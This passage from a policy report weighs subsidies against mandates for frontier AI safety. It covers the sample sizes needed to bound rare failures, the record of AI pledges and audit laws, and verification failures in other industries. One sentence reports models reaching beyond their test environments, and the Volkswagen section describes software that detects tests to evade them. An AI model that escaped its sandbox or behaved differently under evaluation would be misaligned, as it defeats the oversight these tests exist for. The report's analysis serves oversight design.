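A test can also become outdated during a contract. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new METR assessment and reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. The assessment includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. Such tasks may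 be closer to real research, but they need human judges, who can disagree. If a contract keeps the old test, the government may pay for an obsolete result, but if it allows a new one, the developer bears the risk that the requirements will change.

### Why rare disasters escape measurement

Suppose a developer claims that, after training from human feedback, its model gives usable weapons advice in response to fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, that gives

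*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To support the claim, the developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. With one failure, it needs about 47,000. If an expert takes 10 minutes to judge each answer, judging 30,000 answers takes 5,000 hours and costs $500,000 at $100 an hour. A government could afford that, but a claim of fewer than 1 failure in a million would need 3 million trials and cost $50 million.

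An automated judge would be cheaper, but its mistakes weaken the result. If it misses half of the failures, 30,000 trials with no detected failures show only that the true failure rate is below about 2 in 10,000.

The trials also have to be independent. A developer could write 300 dangerous requests and reword each one 100 times to reach 30,000. If the model treats all versions of a request alike, the test has only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1%, a hundred times higher than claimed.

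Above all, the trials must resemble real use. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that tests with automatically marked answers favour clear-cut tasks and so overstate how well AI handles messy work. Naam is writing about capability, but safety tests can have the same bias if they use tidy requests that no criminal would send. Attackers also search for a request that works and then reuse it, so a model that fails in 1 of 10,000 random trials may fail every time for someone who has found the weakness.

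For the worst outcomes, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, nobody can run the trials. The closest substitute is the historical record. If developers release 20 powerful models and none causes a disaster, the record rules out only a risk above about 14% per release. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 15%, slightly too high for so few trials.)

Paying developers for a clean record would achieve little. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. If a government offers $100 million for each year without a disaster, the careless developer can expect $99 million and the careful one $99.9 million. The government would spend almost $100 million to create a $0.9 million reward for being careful.

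### Do rules fare better?

A law against releasing unsafe models would face the same measurement problems as a milestone payment. A regulator would have to choose between the same benchmarks, decide how to count cheating, and find 30,000 realistic trials. A fine for causing a disaster also gives a weak incentive when disasters are rare, though the fine can be much larger than any payment, up to what the developer can pay.

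Most existing rules for frontier developers avoid the need to measure safety by requiring steps, such as publishing a framework in California or having a yearly audit in Illinois. Officials can verify these steps more easily than they could verify that a model is safe, but only because the rules require less. Comparing a law that requires an audit with a subsidy that rewards a safe model therefore exaggerates the law's advantage, because a contract could pay for the same audit.

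Rules can still use imperfect tests, because it takes much less evidence to show that a model is unsafe than to show that it is safe. If a model fails in 1% of trials, 300 trials have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. A regulator can set a minimum standard, such as resisting every publicly known attack, and block a model that visibly fails or fine its developer. Passing would not prove that a model was safe, and the law need not treat it as proof. A regulator can also investigate further when a result is doubtful. Even the spread between METR's figures of 11.3 and 270 hours would justify an investigation, although it could not fairly settle a $20 million payment.

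### Which measures to pay for and which to require

Payment works best for narrow services that customers would not fund, such as having outside specialists rate answers about weapons or attack a model before release. It can also reward results, if independent attackers choose their own methods and the model has to remain useful. The best available measure of those results is probably the number of extra hours experts need to defeat the model's safeguards. The government should pay only for improvement beyond any legal minimum.

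A mandate is better suited to steps that every developer should take, such as keeping training and test records, reporting incidents and giving evaluators access. It can also set minimum standards for which a few failed trials are enough to show that a developer has fallen short. Governments could pay for some of these steps too, but a developer that declined the money would not have to take them.

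Payments and penalties should not depend on total "safety" spending, on benchmark scores that rise with general capability, or on a low count of reported incidents, because a developer can improve all three without making its model safer. A year without a catastrophe is also a poor basis for payment, because even a careless developer will usually avoid a catastrophe in a given year.

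## How AI pledges and AI laws have been kept and checked so far

Since 2023, AI companies have promised the US government that they would test their models, report on them and guard them against theft, and a few laws have made similar steps mandatory. No government paid for the promises, so their record is evidence only about unpaid commitments.

The first big set of AI pledges dates from July 2023, when the Biden White House secured eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models in search of flaws, protect the models' weights, reward outsiders who reported weaknesses, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. The White House set up no system for monitoring whether they kept these promises.

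### What sixteen companies could show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator that these showed the company had met. They did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

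The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), ahead of Anthropic at 80%, and Apple came last at 13%. Average scores varied even more between the eight commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Mean score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
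| Sharing information | 53% | 0 |
| Red teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 11 |

The last row uses the figures in the paper's summary. In the paper's detailed results, the data company Palantir gets full marks for security instead of zero, which raises the mean to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero.

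A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a careful company might keep quiet about security because describing its defences would help thieves. Some companies barely develop models, so they may have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could be harmful, but point out that at least one company publicly met each of the three security indicators, so others could probably disclose more.

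If companies kept a share *q* of their promises and documented a share *s* of the ones they kept, and no company earned a point for a promise it broke, the average score is *q* × *s*. A score of 53% could mean that companies kept every promise and documented 53% of them, or that they kept 53% and documented them all. Readers can't tell from public documents which of these happened, although a government would react to them very differently.

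The high scores also need careful interpretation. Eight of the 16 companies got a full score for marking AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84%. The points also rely on what companies say about themselves, and when a commitment was vague, a company could earn a point despite contrary evidence. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there.

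Two members of the team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole team then settled the rest. A company and a funding agency would probably disagree more often because, unlike the researchers, they would have money at stake.

The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them sell the models. A government that had paid for these commitments could have paid for much that the companies would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after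 making a commitment, partly to show what they did differently.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. The commitments center on a safety framework that each company writes for itself. Nine of the companies had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven included xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. The nine that signed both sets averaged about 64% on Wang and colleagues' indicators, compared with less than 40% for companies that signed only the White House commitments. Companies that make more promises therefore seem to document them better, although a bigger safety staff may explain both. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, signed neither set.

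### Two promises that did not last

In July 2023, the same month as the first White House commitments, OpenAI promised a new research group, the Superalignment team, 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured up to then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, claims that OpenAI did not keep the pledge. Arbel's figure of 1% to 2% for the team's eventual share seems to support his claim.

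The pledge's wording makes it hard to say whether he is right. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing when it made the pledge and 1,000 units later, a team with only 2% of the later total would still have received the 20 units that OpenAI literally promised. OpenAI's computing is unlikely to have grown tenfold in the ten months that the Superalignment team lasted, but the pledge set no minimum for each year, so the company could claim that most of the computing was still to come. Leike helped to run the team, so he is probably the best public witness.

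Anthropic's promise was easier to track. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework it wrote for itself, had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

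Anthropic published the new text, so nobody needed an auditor to discover the change. The weakness was that the company could change its promise alone, and California's act would allow the same change to a legally required framework. The exception for competitors also helps the case for binding rules, because a company that pauses loses ground unless its rivals have to pause too. Anthropic's new policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports. Outsiders can check whether those appear far more easily than they could check what a company would do in an emergency.

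### The White House accord

The Trump administration has also relied on voluntary measures. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president ordered a voluntary system in June 2026 for the government to examine frontier models before release. In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to end confusion about how the government would regulate these models. But the government kept its rulebook private, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether a company is following it.

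Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public one-page document, on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not this accord. Under one clause, companies should make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine connects this clause with incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments.

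Under the accord, each company monitors its models during training and after release for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and must make sure the company fixes any problems.

These four layers resemble the controls that banks and listed companies use, but lack the detail that makes those controls enforceable. National Law Review points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence and no testing method. It doesn't require companies to publish the results, and it gives the board committee no instructions for dealing with a serious finding. No federal agency supervises the arrangement, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Gold and Talcott (2026)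 raised the question of enforcement in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* before the White House released the text.

Two companies could therefore both keep the promise, one with a thorough audit and the other with a superficial one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow assignment, leaves out the major risks and issues a favourable report. The same firm might also have helped design the controls it was checking. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the example is realistic because nothing in the accord rules it out.

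For two months the accord also had no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team, an external auditor and an announced process for putting its controls in place. The companies committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the companies face no penalty for missing the dates.

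The most visible step by a signatory has been Anthropic's decision to host METR's evaluators inside the company. But Anthropic promised this more than two weeks before the accord, so little of this step can be attributed to the accord. None of the other five signatories seems to have publicly named an auditor by early December.

The deadlines make the accord easier to check. In January, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer will be informative. But people won't learn from the name alone what the auditor saw or found. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been fulfilled and require regular public reports. The accord does neither, although it improves on the 2023 commitments by involving an auditor and the board. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws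 or regulations" over time.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

A law can be as hard to check as a pledge. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law does not cover frontier AI safety, but it is the oldest law that requires companies to publish audits of commercial algorithms.

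Local Law 144 audits also measure something much simpler than the safety of a frontier model. An auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* describes a ratio below 0.80 as a conventional warning sign of discrimination. A lack of suitable measures is therefore unlikely to explain any problems with the law.

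For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3%).

The 95% of employers without audit reports did not necessarily break the law. Many may not have used such tools. Others could properly claim an exemption if their managers made the real decisions, because the law applies only when the tool plays a predominant role, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains. If the law covered only a tenth of the 391 employers, the 18 reports would mean that about 46% complied; if it covered half, about 9% did. Outsiders can't tell which is closer, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to publish its reasoning.

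Some employers stopped using AI hiring tools even though the city was not enforcing its law on them, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The law did some good if those tools were biased, though counting audit reports won't show it; if the tools were fair, employers only lost a convenience.

A less innocent explanation is that employers hide bad results. In a subset of 267 employers described in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, researchers found 14 audits and 12 notices. Most of the published audits showed no sign of bias on the usual test, while other research suggested that many hiring tools fail it. The researchers inferred that employers were more likely to publish favourable audits. An unfavourable audit could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination, so a company's lawyers might advise that breaking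 Local Law 144 is less risky than publishing one.

Later evidence also shows few published audits. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) could find only 44 reports, covering 116 audits. Three audit firms had produced more than half of the reports, and only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had a published audit. A published report also doesn't guarantee that the audit was thorough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The White House accord leaves the same choices open, so a law can be as vague as a pledge on the points that matter most to an auditor.

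### How the city checked

The New York State Comptroller audited how the city enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's reviews.

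If all 17 cases were real breaches and included the one the agency found, the agency detected about 6% of them. This figure is rough because the auditors called the cases only potential breaches and 32 companies are a small sample. But if it is about right, the deterrent was weak. With a 1 in 17 chance of being caught, an employer that expected an unfavourable audit to cost it $500,000 in lawsuits would save money on average by staying silent, unless the penalty exceeded $8.5 million.

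The agency's main difficulty was finding out who used the tools. The Comptroller's office said in a statement republished by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) that the agency had trouble identifying breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits. Applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. The law therefore relied on the employers who broke it to reveal themselves. A subsidy partly avoids this problem because companies have to come forward to get the money, although those with something to hide would still stay away.

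Enforcement may now improve. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their employer, DCI Consulting, performs the bias audits that the law requires and would benefit from stricter enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, with an initial budget of $4 million. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to the agency's staff of 450. The agency's largest recent success, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, concerned workers' pay. It is still unclear whether the new staff will find more breaches of Local Law 144.

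### Laws on frontier AI

The laws that apply directly to frontier developers have almost no enforcement record. California's transparency act has been in force since January 2026, and the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models since August. As of early December 2026, neither seems to have led to a public fine.

A lack of fines could mean that developers are complying, that officials have missed breaches, or that officials are resolving problems privately. The Commission may send a company questions without announcing it, and California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. From January 2027, that office must publish an annual summary without company names. Outsiders will then have a first idea of how many incidents developers report, but they still won't know how many go unreported.

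### Comparing the two records

The 53% for the White House commitments and the 5% for New York's audit reports measure different things, so they don't show that pledges work ten times better than laws. All 16 companies scored on the White House commitments had made them, and they earned points for steps they might have taken anyway. In New York, an unknown number of the 391 employers had no duty to publish anything.

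The groups also differ too much for a fair comparison. Journalists and researchers follow OpenAI and Google closely, while hardly anybody checks an ordinary New York employer's hiring page. A regulator wouldn't have to search hundreds of websites to find out which frontier developers to inspect, because there are only about five. But these companies have far more technical secrets than an employer that buys hiring software.

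The 2023 White House commitments were unpaid, so they are a limited guide to subsidies. The White House asked companies for promises but not for evidence, and this accounts for most of what Wang and colleagues could not verify. A government that pays can require evidence as a condition of payment. The disappointing scores are therefore a strong argument against paying for promises with the same wording, but a weak one against paid commitments in general. They also can't show whether companies would report honestly if payment depended on what they reported, because no company in the study stood to lose money from a low score.

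New York's experience is also limited evidence against laws. It shows that a legal duty and a clear measure are not enough if officials don't know whom to inspect or don't inspect carefully. A law with a register of covered companies and compulsory access for inspectors might do much better, but none of the frontier AI laws has been in force long enough to tell.

A better comparison may become possible in 2028, when Illinois starts to require annual audits. Most of the companies that signed the White House accord will probably fall under that law, so the same developers will have both a voluntary audit and a mandatory one. Researchers could then see whether auditors get more access, find more problems or report them more plainly when the audit is mandatory. They would need to read both sets of reports, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the voluntary reports, and developers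 may redact the Illinois reports before the state receives them.

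## What paid, voluntary and mandatory programmes outside AI show

Programmes in other industries offer evidence on whether claims are valid when money depends on them, which the AI pledges cannot offer because they are unpaid. The US government has paid doctors to adopt electronic records and companies to store carbon dioxide underground, China has cut taxes for firms that do research, and a United Nations scheme let Indian wind farms sell carbon credits. Auditors or economists later checked the claims in each programme and counted how many were valid.

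### Claims without proof

Between May 2011 and June 2014, Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, paid about $6.1 billion to 250,470 doctors, dentists and other practitioners for using electronic health records. Each could earn up to $43,720 over several years. To get the money, they declared on a government website that they had met a list of requirements, such as ordering medicines electronically for more than 30% of the patients who took any and reviewing the security of their systems. They had to keep proof for six years, but the agency that ran the programme rarely asked to see it.

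For HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017), auditors asked 100 randomly chosen recipients to show that they qualified. Fourteen failed to do so. Twelve of them lacked records for something they had declared, including six who could not produce the security review. Of the other two, one had reported on 90 days instead of a full year, and the other saw fewer than 20% of his patients at a place with a certified system, when the rules required at least 50%. The auditors estimated that Medicare had wrongly paid $729 million, about 12% of the total. Because the sample was small, the true share of unqualified recipients could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%.

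A missing record doesn't prove that a claim was false, since a doctor may have reviewed the system's security and lost the paperwork. The audit is better evidence that claims were paid without proof than that they were fraudulent. But a funder that can't tell lost paperwork from a false claim hasn't verified the claim.

The agency replied that it already audited the riskiest claims. The inspector general answered that those audits missed errors like those in the sample. Targeted audits tend to find problems the auditor already suspects, and only a random sample gives an error rate for the whole programme.

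The carbon storage credit had far fewer large claimants, so it should have been easier to police. Under section 45Q of the US tax code, a company could claim a credit for carbon dioxide that it stored underground only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved its plan for monitoring the site. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (2020) found that 672 taxpayers claimed just over $1 billion between 2010 and 2019, and that ten of them accounted for 99.9% of it. Those ten claimed $894 million, or 87% of the total, at times when they had no approved plan. By early 2020, only three of the ten had one. The inspector general did not find that the carbon had escaped or that the companies had never stored it, but without the plans the government had no agreed way to check.

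The problem was discovered because the EPA and the tax agency held different figures. According to the Clean Air Task Force (2020), an environmental group, companies were claiming credits for carbon that they had not reported to the EPA. The group wrote that the first sign of the tax agency rejecting such claims was an internal legal memorandum from 2013. Senator Robert Menendez asked for an explanation in November 2019. The inspector general told him that the tax agency's manual did not direct examiners to contact the EPA, and that no agreement required the tax agency to tell the EPA who had claimed credits. Yet the EPA posted every approved plan on its website, so an official could have checked the ten largest claimants against that list.

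The orphan drug credit also divides the work between a specialist agency and the tax agency. In proposals modelled on it, the specialist agency's approval would protect the public only if the tax agency checked for it before paying.

The tax agency had examined 17 of the 25 tax returns that lacked an approved plan and rejected the credit in full in 14. The rejected credits came to about $531 million, so companies had lost an average of 59 cents of each dollar they claimed without a plan, leaving aside interest and any penalties. That is close to the earlier calculation in which repayment alone could not deter cheating. Three audits were still open at the time, so the final share may be higher, but Taxpayers for Common Sense's *TCS Letter to IRS on 45Q* (2024) complained that the government had published no update in almost four years.

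In a statement published by the Carbon Capture Coalition, Keith Tracy of the company Cornerpost CO2 said that "there is no problem with the credit" and blamed a few irresponsible claimants who knew they needed a plan. He is right that the requirement was clear and that examiners applied it consistently. But those few made nearly all the claims, so their failure to comply meant that the credit failed almost completely.

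### Research on paper

China's InnoCom programme offers a better measure of relabelling. After 2008, certified high-tech firms paid corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25%. To qualify, small firms had to spend at least 6% of their sales on research, medium-sized firms 4% and large firms 3%. Firms also needed enough graduates and high-tech products, and had to pass a special audit.

The reward for reaching the threshold could be much larger than the cost of making up a small shortfall. In an invented example, a large firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, a profit of 100 million and research spending of 25 million, which is 5 million below the threshold. If it relabels 5 million yuan of travel and office costs as research, its tax bill falls from 25 million to 15 million, even though it has done no extra research.

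Firms did cluster just above the thresholds. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined how much of their research was real, using tax returns that list research separately from other administrative costs. Those other costs dropped abruptly at the point where a firm qualified. For large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, more than a quarter of the research they needed to report. Large firms showed no such drop at the thresholds for small and medium-sized firms, and those firms showed none at the threshold for large firms, which makes coincidence unlikely. Part of the drop may be legitimate, because a firm might really move money from administration to research, or start to count research that it had previously overlooked.

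Chen and colleagues used these patterns to model large firms and estimated that 24.2% of the research these firms reported was relabelled. The share varied from about 4% for a firm near the bottom of the range to 42% for one near the top. Firms with few good research opportunities relabelled the most.

Relabelled spending made up 24.2% of all reported research, but it must make up a larger share of the increase, because most of the research would have happened without the tax cut. For a firm with the average relabelled share and the median increase in real research (16.4%), every 100 yuan of reported research includes 24 yuan of relabelled spending and 76 yuan of real research. Without the programme, the firm would have spent about 65 yuan. Its reported research has therefore risen by 35 yuan, of which 24, or roughly two thirds, is relabelled. This estimate is rough because it combines figures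 for different firms and assumes honest reporting beforehand, but it shows how a subsidy can increase reported spending much more than the activity itself.

The special audit did not prevent this. Chinese tax records include invoices from a firm's suppliers and customers, so a firm could not easily invent an expense, but it could much more easily put a real one in the wrong category. Chen and colleagues note that an auditor may struggle to spot this in any one firm. AI developers would have even more opportunity to misclassify spending, because so much of their work serves both safety and capability.

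Chen and colleagues found that most of the reported research was real, and they estimate that doubling real research raises a firm's productivity by 9%. They do not conclude that governments should stop subsidising research. They also found that where relabelling is easy, a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit, because inspectors can concentrate on the few firms that apply. A government with about five frontier developers to inspect would get that benefit under either design.

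### Wind farms that needed no help

The main problem with the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, the world's largest carbon offset scheme, was whether projects needed its credits to get built, rather than false claims. A wind farm in a developing country, for example, earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it was supposed to save, and sold the credits to companies in richer countries, which could then emit more. An outside verifier confirmed that the wind farms existed and generated electricity, but a credit represented a real saving only if the farm would not have been built without the credits.

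Applicants had to convince the Indian environment ministry, an accredited private evaluator and the scheme's executive board of this. A project passed the standard test if its expected rate of return was below a benchmark without the credits and above it with them. Applicants supplied the forecasts, often with subjective arguments or without the underlying data, and the authorities could not verify them.

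Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, tested the result without relying on forecasts. They collected data on 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of which had registered for credits, and looked for pairs in the same state and year. If a farm with credits was bigger, windier and closer to the electricity grid than one built without them, it was almost certainly more profitable and would have gone ahead anyway. In 2011, for example, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi in Gujarat received credits. A 7.5-megawatt farm finished that year at Surajbari, ten miles away, received none, although it had less wind and was three miles farther from the nearest substation.

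By this test, 257 of the 476 farms did not need the money, and they accounted for 52% of the credits. These figures are minimums, because the test counted only farms that were superior on all three measures. Calel and colleagues calculate that a hidden advantage among the unsubsidised farms, such as a cheap loan, would overturn the result only if it matched both the farms' real need and the scheme's decisions almost perfectly.

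Even a lottery would have given fewer credits to farms that didn't need them. Calel and colleagues attribute this partly to the Indian authorities, who often favoured large farms on good sites because they wanted projects that contributed as much as possible to the country's development goals. Those farms were the most likely to succeed without credits. A government that reserved AI subsidies for companies with a record of "safety leadership", as in Arbel's proposed charter, could make the same mistake, because the company that already does the most safety work would look like the best candidate but might change its behaviour least.

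A wasted carbon credit also did more damage than a wasted grant, because it allowed somebody else to pollute. Calel and colleagues put the extra emissions at 28 million tonnes. To make up for that, the remaining farms would have had to save just over two tonnes for every credit they received. Similarly, Ball's proposal would protect certified AI developers from some lawsuits. If a developer would have met the standard anyway, the public would give up its right to bring those lawsuits and get no additional safety in return.

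Designers of offset schemes have been slow to learn from this. According to VoxDev, a site where economists write about their research, the Paris Agreement's trading system and new carbon markets in China and India all allow offsets under similar rules.

### Good company for poor performers

The American chemical industry founded Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. No government paid for it. The industry's trade association made it a condition of membership, and companies promised to follow more than 100 management practices. These practices required steps rather than results, so a company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association did not expel any company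 for failing to comply in the programme's first decade.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants. King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and adjusted for its size and branch of the industry. Members polluted more than comparable non-members. They also improved more slowly in most of the tests, though this difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for fixed differences between companies. No test showed any sign that membership had sped up a company's improvement.

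King and Lenox suggest that some poor performers used the programme to hide their records, since outsiders could no longer tell careful companies from careless ones by their promises. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the programme did little. Companies already in the trade association when the programme began had to adopt it to stay, so many of them did not seek it out. Companies that joined later were no dirtier than existing members. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more carefully.

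Over the same period, the whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed most of the industry's improvement to public pressure and more efficient production, though a reader of the association's publicity could easily have credited Responsible Care. King and Lenox could evaluate the voluntary programme separately from the general trend only because federal law required members and non-members alike to report their emissions.

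*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article by King, reports that the industry later added outside verification to Responsible Care, along with a system for disciplining companies that did not comply. Members then became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. King partly credits his own research for the reforms, so he is not a neutral judge of them, but he was also the programme's best-known critic.

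Good figures can make a programme look better than it is. Since 1982, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) for workplaces with exemplary safety systems. Members are not paid, but they benefit in kind through public recognition and exemption from routine inspections. OSHA has long advertised that injury rates at member sites are about half the average for their industries.

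That is very weak evidence of what the programme achieves, because a workplace generally needs a below-average injury rate to get full membership. Suppose an industry has ten factories with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 injuries a year for every 100 workers. The average is 5.5. If the programme admits the five safest factories, its members average 3, or 45% below the industry, on the day they join, before the programme has prevented any injuries.

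The injury counts also come from employers' own records, and an employer whose site could lose its status has a reason to record fewer injuries. OSHA inspects sites before it admits them, which is more than Responsible Care did at first. But in 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that OSHA's controls did not ensure that only qualified sites took part in VPP. Some sites had stayed in after they stopped meeting the standard. OSHA's files often did not show what it had done after a worker died at a member site. The office also criticised OSHA for not assessing whether the programme worked.

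For AI, the exemption from inspections is the most worrying feature, because the simpler compliance in Arbel's charter could have the same effect.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars were subject to a mandatory rule with a numerical limit, an official test and heavy penalties. From the 2009 model year, the company sold cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. They passed the official tests for about six years. The company sold roughly half a million of them in the United States and 11 million worldwide.

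Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem without legal powers. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, had hired them to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. Two were Volkswagens, and their emissions, published in 2014, were far over the limit. The researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission, because anybody can get hold of a car and drive it.

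Regulators then used legal powers that a private group does not have. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but regulators found that the update had not solved the problem. The company admitted the cheating only when the EPA and California's regulator made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to $4.3 billion in US penalties. Few subsidies are so large that the threat of losing one would put this much pressure on a company.

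A milestone payment based on the same laboratory test would have been just as easy to obtain by cheating, because the test would have been as predictable under a contract as it was under the law.

### Which lessons apply to five developers

The table shows who was supposed to check each programme and what eventually revealed its problems.

| Programme | Original check | What revealed the problem | Main failure |
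|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Agency, with few requests for proof | Random audit | Payment without proof |
| Carbon storage credit | Tax agency | Conflicting figures at two agencies | Claims without an approved plan |
| Chinese research tax cut | Special audit | Other costs falling at the threshold | Relabelling |
| Wind farm credits | Ministry, private evaluator and UN board | Comparison with unsubsidised farms | Payment for what would have happened anyway |
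| Responsible Care | Companies themselves | Emissions reports required by law | Weak performers and no visible benefit |
| VPP | OSHA inspection | Government audit | Sites that kept a status they had lost the right to |
| Volkswagen | Official laboratory test | Independent road tests | Cheating on a known test |

These cases are useful for showing how failures happen and who finds them, but they can't show whether paid schemes fail more often than laws. Only one of the seven is a mandatory rule, while four involve direct payments or tradable credits. Economists and auditors are also more likely to write about programmes that went wrong.

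In most of these programmes, the decisive evidence came from a source other than the company's application. Outsiders have fewer such sources for AI. A cloud provider's bills could confirm how much computing a developer rented, but a developer that owns its data centres holds most of the records itself. No public register of AI incidents compares with the emissions reports that King and Lenox used.

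Most of these statistical methods would not work for frontier AI because there are too few developers. Chen and colleagues could detect firms clustering at a threshold because they had hundreds of thousands of tax returns, and Calel and colleagues needed hundreds of unsubsidised wind farms for comparison. If a government subsidised all five or so frontier developers, there would be no unsubsidised ones to compare them with. Random sampling still works within a company, though not across the industry. An auditor could pick 100 of a developer's safety tests at random and ask for the complete records of each, as the Medicare auditors did with doctors.

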